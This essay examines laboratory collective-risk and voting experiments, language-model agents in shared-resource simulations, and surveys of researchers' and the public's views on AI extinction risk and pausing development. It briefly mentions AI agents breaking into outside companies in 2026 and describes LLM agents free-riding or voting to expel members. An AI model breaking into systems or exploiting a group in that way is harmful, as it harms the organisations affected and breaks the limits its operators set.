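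The paper calls the low contributors "extortioners", which seems too strong a label, since it also covers someone who gave £18. But low contributors do have an advantage. If two players give nothing, the other four can still save the group by giving £30 each and keeping £10. If three give nothing, the rest must give everything they have, so they gain nothing by continuing. The players who care most about the outcome can therefore make up for free-riding only up to a point.

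Milinski and Innocenti also tested whether smaller losses along the way would get people to contribute. In two-thirds of the groups, every player paid a penalty whenever the group was behind schedule in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. The penalty stayed at £1 in some groups and rose from £1 to £16 in others. Groups could avoid the penalties at no extra cost, because the payments counted towards the final target. Yet only 9 of 30 groups avoided every small penalty and only 12 of 30 avoided every rising one, and about as many groups reached the final target as without penalties. This is discouraging for anyone who expects a few moderate AI accidents to make reluctant developers cooperate, though a real accident might also teach people something about the danger, which the penalties did not.

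Letting players communicate seems to help more. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Committed free-riders ignored the messages, but cooperative players became more willing to keep paying when the group had fallen behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

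All of these groups knew exactly how much they had to pay to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) made that amount uncertain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. In their game, ten players buy poker chips, and each loses 15 euros if the group's total falls below a threshold. Each has 11 euros to spend on chips, plus 20 euros they can't spend. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost 1 euro each. Every chip also pays 5 cents to each member of the group. Before buying, the players propose a group target and pledge individual contributions, but neither is binding.

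Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If each player buys 15, each ends with 32.50 euros, compared with 16 euros if nobody buys any. A player who expects the others to buy their share will buy the last few chips needed, because missing the threshold would cost 15 euros. The group has a coordination problem because each player wants to pay as long as the others do.

Now suppose a random draw sets the threshold between 100 and 200 after the players have paid. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5-cent return, the buyer gets back 20 cents for a 1-euro chip. Each player is better off leaving the expensive chips to others, so the uncertainty turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. Without those chips, the group can't get past 100.

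The same chip is worth 2 euros to the ten players together. If they decided jointly and gave all ten equal weight, they would keep buying chips until the group had 200. The case for deciding together is very strong here, even though the players agree completely about the danger, because a player acting alone considers only their own tenth of the benefit.

Cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain about the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no real difference. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can face and still cooperate. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range $w$ chips wide, the chip lowers the buyer's expected loss by $15/w$ euros. Buying it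 is therefore worthwhile only if $15/w \ge 0.95$, or when the range is at most 15.8 chips. They tested ranges above and below that limit, with ten groups of ten students per range.

| Possible threshold | Value to the buyer of a lower risk, per chip | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | up to €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
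| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | none | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not completely safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. Ten groups is a small sample, but Barrett and Dannenberg had calculated beforehand where this change in outcomes should occur, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

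Uncertainty about the threshold changed what players promised as well as what they paid. With little uncertainty, players mostly proposed the target that was best for the group and pledged what they meant to give. With more uncertainty, they used proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. A government that reads an ambitious pledge as a sign of ambitious action could therefore be badly wrong when the threshold is unclear. Still, a companion experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) found that people gave more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold at all.

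### Warnings that arrive halfway

These players had only one chance to pay, whereas states and companies can watch each other and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore let players pay over ten rounds in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. The 240 participants played in groups of six with 40 dollars each, and anyone in a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of their savings. When players knew the threshold was 120 dollars, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average. When the threshold could be anything from 0 to 240 dollars, the chance fell to 42%.

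Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty undermined cooperation, but their own calculations suggest a milder reading. The groups gave 101 dollars on average, close to the group's best total of about 107 and far above the 11 or so expected from selfish players. They still faced disaster more often than not, because even 107 dollars gave only a 44% chance of escape and guaranteed safety would have cost them all their money. Barrett and Dannenberg's game is better evidence of free-riding, since paying for complete safety was the best choice for the group there.

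In two further conditions, the experimenters announced halfway through the game that they had narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Narrowing it to 84 to 156 dollars did not help, and the probability of avoiding the loss was 38%. With a range of 108 to 132 dollars, the probability rose from 42% to 61%. With ten groups per condition, that rise could be due to chance, though payments in the second half of the game clearly increased. Only two of the ten groups with the narrowest range paid the 132 dollars that would have guaranteed their safety, which required 22 dollars from each member, 2 dollars more than a fair share of the expected threshold.

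Reviewing earlier work, Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that uncertainty about the timing or size of a loss sometimes helps cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold generally hurts it, most of all when players don't know the odds. AI is roughly in that last situation, because nobody can say how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, and experts don't agree on a range, let alone one as narrow as 10%.

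Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Stangenberg (2025) in which players could pay to learn the exact threshold. Groups succeeded more often when this was possible, and more often still when players could see who had bought the information. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also present a model in which buying information benefits an individual only when it costs much less than contributing. When buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation emerges at lower levels of risk. This supports exchanging information, but false information reduces success in the model, especially when it starts with the best-connected members of a network.

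### From 40 euros to extinction

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments are good evidence that cooperation collapses when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, but applying that result to extinction is much harder.

The students who played in Bonn earned an average of only 4.33 euros from the game, and Barrett and Dannenberg set aside 20 euros per player so that nobody could lose their own money. Larger stakes would not necessarily make cooperation easier. People might take far more care if their lives were at risk, but restraint would also cost more, since an AI developer might give up billions rather than a few euros.

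The losses are also reversible. Students who lose the money can play again, and Barrett and Dannenberg's participants had five practice rounds before the one that counted, but nobody could learn from an extinction this way. Nearly all of the participants are students playing for themselves, whereas a negotiator or chief executive answers to voters or shareholders and has advisers to do the calculations.

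Giving money differs from forgoing a technology because a free-rider in the game gets richer but gains no power over the other players, whereas a developer that keeps going while others pause may come to dominate them. Some of the games also gave people an extra reason to contribute, which a company shelving a product lacks. Milinski and Innocenti promised to spend the fund on planting trees, and Luo and colleagues bought emission permits with theirs, so a player who cared about the climate could give without caring about the group.

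Several of these differences make the laboratory problem easier than the real one. The players face the same loss, agree on the odds because the experimenter states them, and see what everyone has paid. AI developers disagree about the odds and can hide what they are doing. Laboratory failures are therefore more worrying for AI than laboratory successes are reassuring.

Real parties have an important advantage over the players in most of these games because they can set up institutions. In the games, each player decides separately what to give, and nobody can hold the others to a promise. A body with the power to bind all six players in the original game could collect 20 euros from each. The failures are therefore evidence of how much goodwill achieves when payment is voluntary, but much weaker evidence of what the same people would do if they had to decide together.

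## Experiments on voting, representatives and unequal power

A binding vote can protect a shared resource that people would destroy if each chose separately, even when the voters gain nothing from protecting it. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for five new players, the next "generation". If they took more, every later generation got nothing.

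Each generation had an 80% chance of being followed by another. A player earned the most by taking 20 units, because later generations had no way to reward restraint or punish greed. But if every generation took only 50 units in total, all generations together would collect an average of 250, compared with 100 if the first generation took everything.

The experimenters started 20 pools under each of three rules. The players were Americans recruited online, who could earn up to a dollar on top of a fixed fee. Under the first rule, each player chose how much to take, and 68% took a fair share of 10 units or less. Yet only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none survived to a fourth generation.

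Under the second rule, each player proposed an amount and everyone had to take the median, the third largest of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived to the end of their games.

Under the third rule, the vote bound only three of the five players, and the other two took what they liked without hearing the result. Over all generations, groups sustained the pool 32% of the time, compared with 6% when everyone chose separately and 100% when the vote bound everyone. (A group that inherited an empty pool counts as a failure.)

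The partial vote saved 70% of the pools in the first generation, but a pool that failed once was lost for good, so the risk built up over generations. In simulations based on the players' real choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5% under the partial one. Two players who are not bound by the vote can take 40 of the 50 safe units, which leaves the three bound players about 3 each. An agreement that covers three of five leading AI developers could have the same problem.

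The full vote became less reliable as players had to give up more to sustain the pool. When the pool refilled only if players took 30 units or fewer, groups sustained it 71% of the time.

### Why the middle voter matters

Suppose that in a group of five, careful players take 10 units each and reckless players take 20. If everyone chooses separately, a single reckless player empties the pool, so the most reckless member effectively decides for the group, much as in the unilateralist's curse. If the group votes and everyone must take the median amount, three careful players are enough to preserve the pool. When 68% of people are careful, a random group of five has a 15% chance of being all careful and an 81% chance of including at least three careful players.

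Voting also led more players to choose the careful option, raising their share from 68% to 88% and the chance of a careful majority to 99%. Many people will hold back if others do too, and a binding vote guarantees that they won't hold back alone.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) separated the effect of the median rule from the effect of voting on people's behaviour by applying the rule to the choices of people who had not voted. In their version, the pool refilled if a group took at most 40 units. When people knew this limit, simulated groups refilled the pool 19% of the time without a vote, 33% when the median rule was applied to the same choices, and 90% when people voted. Most of the improvement therefore came from changed behaviour. When people knew only that the limit was between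 30 and 50 units, the figures were 8%, 56% and 78%, so most of the improvement came from the rule.

The 78% figure does not establish that voting can overcome the uncertainty that destroyed cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, because the true limit was always 40 units, the middle of the range. A group that took exactly 40 was safe every time, although its members had reason to think they were running a risk of nearly 50%. The vote usually kept groups from taking more than 40, but to be sure of safety, members would have had to take only 6 units each.

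A median vote fails when most members are reckless. If three of the five players propose 20 units, everyone takes 20 and the pool is lost. Voting can also do worse than separate choices. If three players want 12 units each and two want 5, they take 46 in total when they choose separately, and the pool survives. Under a vote, all five take 12, for a total of 60, and the pool is lost because the two careful players can no longer make up for the others.

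In these experiments, careful players gave up their own money for strangers. A binding vote should be more likely to succeed when the voters would suffer the loss themselves. For example, in the basic collective-risk game, even a selfish player facing a 90% risk would vote to make everyone pay a fair share. But a reckless majority can form if most voters profit from the danger, as in the earlier example where six parties outvoted four to launch a harmful project.

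Hauser and colleagues also report that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones score higher on an index of sustainable energy. This correlation is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because the index partly measures energy security and affordability, and democracies differ from other countries in many ways.

### Representatives who pay less than their share

States negotiate through governments, which have to satisfy their own voters. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) added representatives who answer to voters to the collective-risk game. The experiment divided each of 15 groups of 18 students into six "countries" of three. One representative per country decided how much of the country's combined 120 euros to contribute. Each group needed 360 euros to escape a 90% risk of losing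 whatever it had left, so a country's fair share was 60 euros.

Each group played three games. A computer picked the first representatives at random. After each of the first two games, each country's members could keep their representative or elect another. In most groups, members also wrote election pledges that only their own country could read. For comparison, 15 groups of six and 15 groups of 18 played without representatives.

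Representatives did worse than individuals in the first game, before anyone had voted. Of the 15 groups with representatives, 5 met the target, compared with 9 of the 15 groups of six individuals. The representatives were ordinary players chosen by lot, so the most likely explanation is that people bargain harder when they act for others who are watching.

After the first game, the representatives whom voters kept had contributed less than those they dismissed. After the second, this was only a tendency, but voters favoured candidates who had pledged less than a fair share. However, players tended to vote for candidates whose pledges resembled their own. Those with selfish pledges voted for selfish candidates 71% of the time, and those with fair pledges voted for fair candidates 79% of the time.

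Milinski and colleagues call selfish players "extortioners", a term from the theory of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortioner consistently gives less than the others' average, but in a way that still makes it best for the others, taken together, to meet the target. Suppose one player in the basic six-player game always gives half of the others' average. If the other five meet the target, they pay about 21.80 euros each and keep 18.20, while the extortioner pays 10.90 and keeps 29.10. If the five give nothing, each can expect to keep only 4 euros.

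Unlike the strong party in the bargaining models, an extortioner has no better outside option, because the extortioner also loses money if the group fails. The extortioner gains an advantage by refusing to give way while the others fear the loss. If the risk were only 50%, the other five could expect to keep 20 euros each by giving nothing, which is more than 18.20, so they would have no reason to pay.

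The table shows in how many of the 15 groups the fair players made up everything that the selfish players had failed to pay.

| Who decided | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |

The groups with representatives recovered from their bad start, although the increase in the number that met the target could be due to chance. Fair players paid for most of the improvement by giving more from one game to the next, while selfish players' contributions did not clearly rise. In one group of six, three selfish players gave a total of 44 euros instead of 60, and the other three covered the missing 16. The selfish players kept an average of about 25.30 euros each, and the fair players kept about 14.70.

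This is direct evidence that a group can reach a shared goal when its toughest bargainers set the terms. These terms are unfair, but the fair players were still better off than if the group had failed. The danger is that too many parties will bargain this hard, as probably happened in the groups that missed the target.

Milinski and colleagues also suggest that extortion helps to prevent disaster by pushing fair players to give more. Their experiment can't establish this, because selfish players took part in all but one of the 135 games, which left only one game without them for comparison. The groups with representatives also had the highest share of selfish players, and over the three games these groups gave less towards their targets than the groups of six did.

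### Rich players, poor players and promises

All the countries in that experiment were equally rich. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) compares groups with equal and unequal wealth. In the experiment, 240 students played the basic game in groups of six, with a 50% risk of loss, but a computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it took 2 euros a round from each player. In the unequal groups, it took 4 euros a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left three "poor" players with 28 euros and three "rich" ones with 40. In half of the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they meant to give.

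| Starting positions | Groups that met the target without pledges | Groups that met the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success harder and pledges seem to have helped, but with ten groups per condition, even the rise from two successes to six could be due to chance. In the last three rounds, groups gave almost exactly what they had pledged. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, pledges were much less reliable when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range. Non-binding pledges may therefore work best when everyone knows how much the group needs.

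The poor players had little reason to accept an equal split of the remaining cost. If everyone gave 2 euros in each of the last seven rounds, the group would meet its target, and each rich player would keep 26 euros and each poor player 14. If nobody gave anything more, each rich player would keep 20 euros on average and each poor player 14. The equal split would therefore gain each rich player 6 euros and each poor player nothing. Nash's formula would share the gain equally, with each rich player giving 17 euros in the remaining rounds and each poor player giving 11.

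The successful groups went further, with rich and poor players each giving about 20 euros over the whole game, including the computer's payments. The rich therefore gave up roughly everything they could have expected to gain from success. In the groups that failed, the rich gave an average of 12.83 euros and the poor 18.17. The poor players in those groups did not make up for the rich players' low contributions the way fair players made up for selfish ones in the other experiment.

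The difference in risk may explain this. At 90% risk, paying for somebody else is usually better than letting the group fail, but at 50%, a poor player who refuses an equal split loses nothing on average. If the same is true of states, a weak state that is certain of the danger will accept worse terms than one that has doubts, and a strong state will have to offer more for a weak state's cooperation while the evidence is mixed.

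In the first round that players controlled, the rich also gave more in successful groups (an average of 3.17 euros) than in failing ones (2.06 euros). This doesn't prove that the early payments persuaded anyone, since groups with generous rich players might have succeeded anyway. After the experiment, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should have given more.

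### Extra votes, vetoes and punishment

Tavoni and colleagues made some players richer, but gave them no more say over anyone else's money. In the experiments on median voting, every voter had one vote and nobody had a veto. We can calculate how unequal votes would change the result if players made the same choices. Suppose three players in Hauser and colleagues' game propose 10 units and two propose 20. If one of the players proposing 20 gets three votes, that pair has four of the seven votes, so the median rises to 20 and the pool is lost. Giving three votes to a player who proposes 10 could equally save a group in which most players propose 20. But people might propose different amounts if they knew the votes were unequal.

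The effect of a veto would again depend on what happens when the players don't agree. If nobody could take anything until all five agreed, a single careful player could hold out for 10 units each. If a failed vote sent everyone back to choosing separately, a single reckless player could block the agreement and then take 20. The partial vote comes closest to testing the second case, because the two free players could each ignore the decision. Most pools under the partial vote did not last.

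Hauser and colleagues also cite experiments in which individuals can punish one another, and some punish the people who cooperate most. Putting sanctions to a vote can prevent this, because usually only a minority wants to punish cooperators. This is a reason for a joint body to decide penalties by vote instead of letting each member impose its own. Voting would not protect members who show restraint if most of the others wanted to punish them for it.

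### Language models as players

Researchers have begun running similar games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a resource such as a fishery and must leave enough of it to regrow. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was important for success.

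*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates propose a plan for the fishery and the other agents vote, but each agent still decides privately how much to catch. In groups of eight agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and instructed to be truthful, the fishery survived in none of the runs without a leader, 53% of those with a fixed leader and 63% of those with elected leaders. Survival rose to 90% when a fixed leader was instructed to care about the group and fell to zero when a fixed leader was instructed to compete. Elections are therefore useful mainly as protection against a bad leader.

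Some of the improvement may not come from leadership. Half of the agents in the groups with elections were candidates, and the researchers had instructed some of them to value other agents' rewards. Those candidates tended to catch less, and the groups without leaders had no agents with such instructions.

Unlike many of the students who voted in Milinski and colleagues' experiment, the models preferred generous candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes. But the models were choosing someone to guide their whole group, whereas the students were choosing someone to bargain with other countries. People might also elect a generous leader to guide their own group.

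The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) can write binding laws and pass them by majority vote. A run succeeds if the community lasts twelve rounds without anyone starving, even if it has expelled members. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75% in 40 runs per condition, but this gain is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could support only four of the five agents, the success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often drafted laws to expel a member but passed only 3.4% of them.

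Rehm also let a single agent pass laws without a vote. Every expulsion law then passed, but the success rate rose to only 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. A shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, usually with all five members still present, because the agents could vote to support those who were short of food. The reserve worked somewhat like a fund for side payments, since nobody had to lose everything for the group to survive.

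In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play the original collective-risk game. Four of them gave about a fair share at every risk above zero, whereas human groups in the original experiment succeeded much more often when the risk was high. Several models could correctly identify which choice paid better but hardly changed what they gave. Four models contributed even when there was no risk, so a high success rate in this game is poor evidence that a model understands the danger.

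Steady cooperation was also fragile. Six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always met the target by giving almost exactly 2 units each per round. When another model, Qwen3-235B, replaced one of them, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Groups that gave more than necessary could still meet the target when this happened.

These experiments are weak evidence of how states would behave. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains, the five agents in a standard GovSim run all use the same model, so they are more like five copies of one player than five governments with different histories and interests. Their choices can also depend heavily on wording. In Rehm's tests, changing one sentence of the instructions raised the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The agents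 don't answer to citizens, and most of them can't leave to start a rival fishery.

The simulations are more useful for deciding what to test on people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) recommends using models to find promising designs and predict their results, because large experiments with people are difficult and expensive. Researchers could simulate hundreds of combinations of voting weights and vetoes, then test the few that matter most with human groups.

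## Whether survival is a shared objective in practice

A government could refuse to sign a treaty pausing AI development for different reasons. Its leaders may care less about survival than other leaders do. They may care as much but think AI is very unlikely to kill everybody. Or they may share the other governments' fears but think a pause would make things worse, for instance by letting a secret project take the lead.

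Leaders who care less about survival undermine the claim that it is a shared objective, and their different values can stop parties from protecting it together. Disagreements about the risk or the remedy can also stop them, even if they all share the objective. Better evidence can settle a disagreement about the risk, and perhaps one about the remedy, but parties with different values have to bargain.

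Asking people whether they support a pause doesn't reveal whether they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be. Suppose Ann thinks a project carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and counts the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, while Ben thinks the risk is 10% and counts the loss as 100. Each expects to lose 10, so both would accept the project for a gain of 15 and refuse it for a gain of 5. Researchers can detect the difference by asking each for a probability, or by telling both to assume the same one. If both assume 5%, Ann expects to lose 50 and Ben 5, so Ann would refuse the project for a gain of 15 and Ben would accept it. To find out whether people disagree about remedies, researchers also have to ask how they think a pause would change the risk.

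### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal in 2023, according to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

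Researchers in the survey estimated the chance of progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round. In the latest round, the average estimate was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

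This spread is wide enough to divide people who want exactly the same things. Suppose each researcher must decide on the earlier project, with a gain of 15 and a possible loss of 100, and uses their own answer as the risk. Anyone who puts the risk below 15% would go ahead. That includes at least half of them, since the median is 10%, so the project would probably pass a majority vote. But the highest answers pull the average above 15%, so a body that averaged their beliefs would stop it. (The real question covered everything AI might do, so this only illustrates how far apart the answers are.)

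The answers are judgements about something that has never happened, and they can change with the wording of the question. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098 instead. The question about extinction also covers disempowerment, so part of the 10% estimate may reflect outcomes that not every party wants to avoid, such as a permanent dictatorship. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that in an earlier forecasting tournament, the estimated chance of AI causing extinction alone this century was near 3%.

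The results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who worry about extinction could equally be more willing to answer questions about it. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event, probably in part because people who fear AI are more likely to attend.

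Some alarming figures refer to disasters much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed over three rounds judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030, but a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Almost every party would want to avoid such a disaster, but a party might survive it and come out ahead of its rivals.

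Experts disagree partly because they know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If learning the arguments makes people worry, sharing knowledge would narrow the disagreement, but it may be that people who already worry read more about the subject. More study also might not resolve the disagreement. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that among 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some thought too little was known to give a number.

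### Agreeing on the danger but not the remedy

Researchers who see a serious danger don't necessarily want to slow down. AI Impacts also asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In the latest round, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that about 35% chose a faster pace and about 35% a slower one.

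The median estimate of the risk doubled between the two rounds, from 5% to 10%, while the share of researchers who preferred a slower pace hardly changed. The doubling exaggerates the change in beliefs, since the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Still, half of the researchers see at least a 10% risk, and only about a third want a slower pace. We would expect more of them to want one if fear of catastrophe were the main influence on their views about pace.

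Opinion may have changed since AI agents broke into outside companies in 2026. That October, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. But a little over 40% gave a catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, a smaller share than in the AI Impacts survey. The sample is small and the questions differ, but the results again suggest that researchers can change their views on the pace of development without changing their views on risk.

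People who have worked at the leading laboratories also disagree about what to do. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and stays because he believes his work lowers it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own.

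*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace of AI development at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are unrepresentative, so we can't infer from this sample how common each view is. The interviews do show that people can fear the same outcome and still disagree about whether to work for a developer, regulate it or shut it down.

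### What the public wants

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought this somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults a similar question for Politico in September 2026, a few days after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Majorities of both Kamala Harris's voters (70%) and Donald Trump's (60%) saw at least a moderate risk.

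In the same poll, 48% favoured a pause because AI is already "good enough", and 31% favoured continuing because of the benefits. So at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause. They may doubt that a pause would work or think the benefits justify the danger, but the poll results don't show which.

Many Americans seem unpersuaded by AI developers' usual reason for not slowing down, which is that their rivals won't. In an AI Policy Institute survey cited in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, 65% thought American companies should pace AI development even if China would not agree to do the same.

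It is hard to know how seriously to take such answers. SmarterArticles points out that people who expect AI to destroy humanity keep using it, and that 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. These people can still be sincere, since one person giving up a chatbot would barely change the risk. But respondents can also tick "very likely" without much thought and without any consequence to themselves.

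*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and chose between them. Each proposal aimed either at people's safety or at innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected the choice.

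Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. The gaps on the other two features were only about 3 percentage points. The table shows which option respondents in each country favoured.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
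| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

"Safety" here meant protection from AI harms in general, so a respondent may have been thinking of surveillance or unfair dismissal rather than extinction. Respondents who saw AI as riskier also favoured safety more strongly, so the choices reflect beliefs as well as values, as Ann's and Ben's did.

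China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are the only countries in the table whose respondents did not favour international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this result with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. The result also fits the bargaining models, in which a party with a good outside option gains least from sharing control. The parties whose participation matters most may therefore face the least pressure from their citizens to join.

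People who favour international regulation may also reject a rule under which their own country can lose a vote. An American might support international control with an American veto but oppose it with one vote per country. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary how an international body would decide. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between bodies with different voting weights, vetoes and powers to order a shutdown. The most useful finding would be a rule that majorities in both China and the United States accept even though it could sometimes overrule their own government.

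### Whether existential safety is a minority's priority

Some critics think existential safety is the concern of a small movement that presents it as everyone's. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the concern to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good. It reports the critics' view that speculation about future disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It also criticizes how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction.

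The best evidence for this objection comes from a survey that did not mention extinction and so did not prompt respondents to name it. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers analyzed, 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% mentioned the alignment or control of AI.

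But by this measure, hardly any worry about AI is widely shared. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6% of respondents. Few people would name a house fire as their biggest worry, yet nearly everyone wants to avoid one. The argument from weight requires only this weaker kind of agreement, because survival gains weight from every party that cares about it, even if each cares more about something else.

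The AI Impacts survey shows that researchers can give disaster a real chance and still worry more about other problems. About half gave human extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. But when they rated possible problems over the next thirty years, 83% found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

The objection is more convincing when applied to the measures governments take in the name of survival. A licensing rule might keep small firms out of the market, and money for research on extinction might otherwise have paid for enforcing privacy law. Even if everyone wants to survive, some people can have good reason to oppose such measures. Their reasons will affect a joint decision only if the people who lose out have some influence over it.

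Concern for safety extends beyond the elite. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Portfolio also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. A committee of experts and executives might accept more risk than the public would, because its members expect more benefit from the technology.

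### The price of safety and the people who would decide

These surveys don't measure how much people would give up for safety. In the collective-risk games, players who all wanted to avoid a loss often failed to pay enough to avoid it. A survey could ask whether a developer should release an AI system that has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone but would bring a cure for a common cancer ten years sooner. Researchers could vary the odds and the number of years to find where each person's answer changes. Everyone would be judging the same risk and the same cure, so differences in their answers would mostly reflect values. Some people would probably ignore the stated odds and use their own, so the survey should ask for those too.

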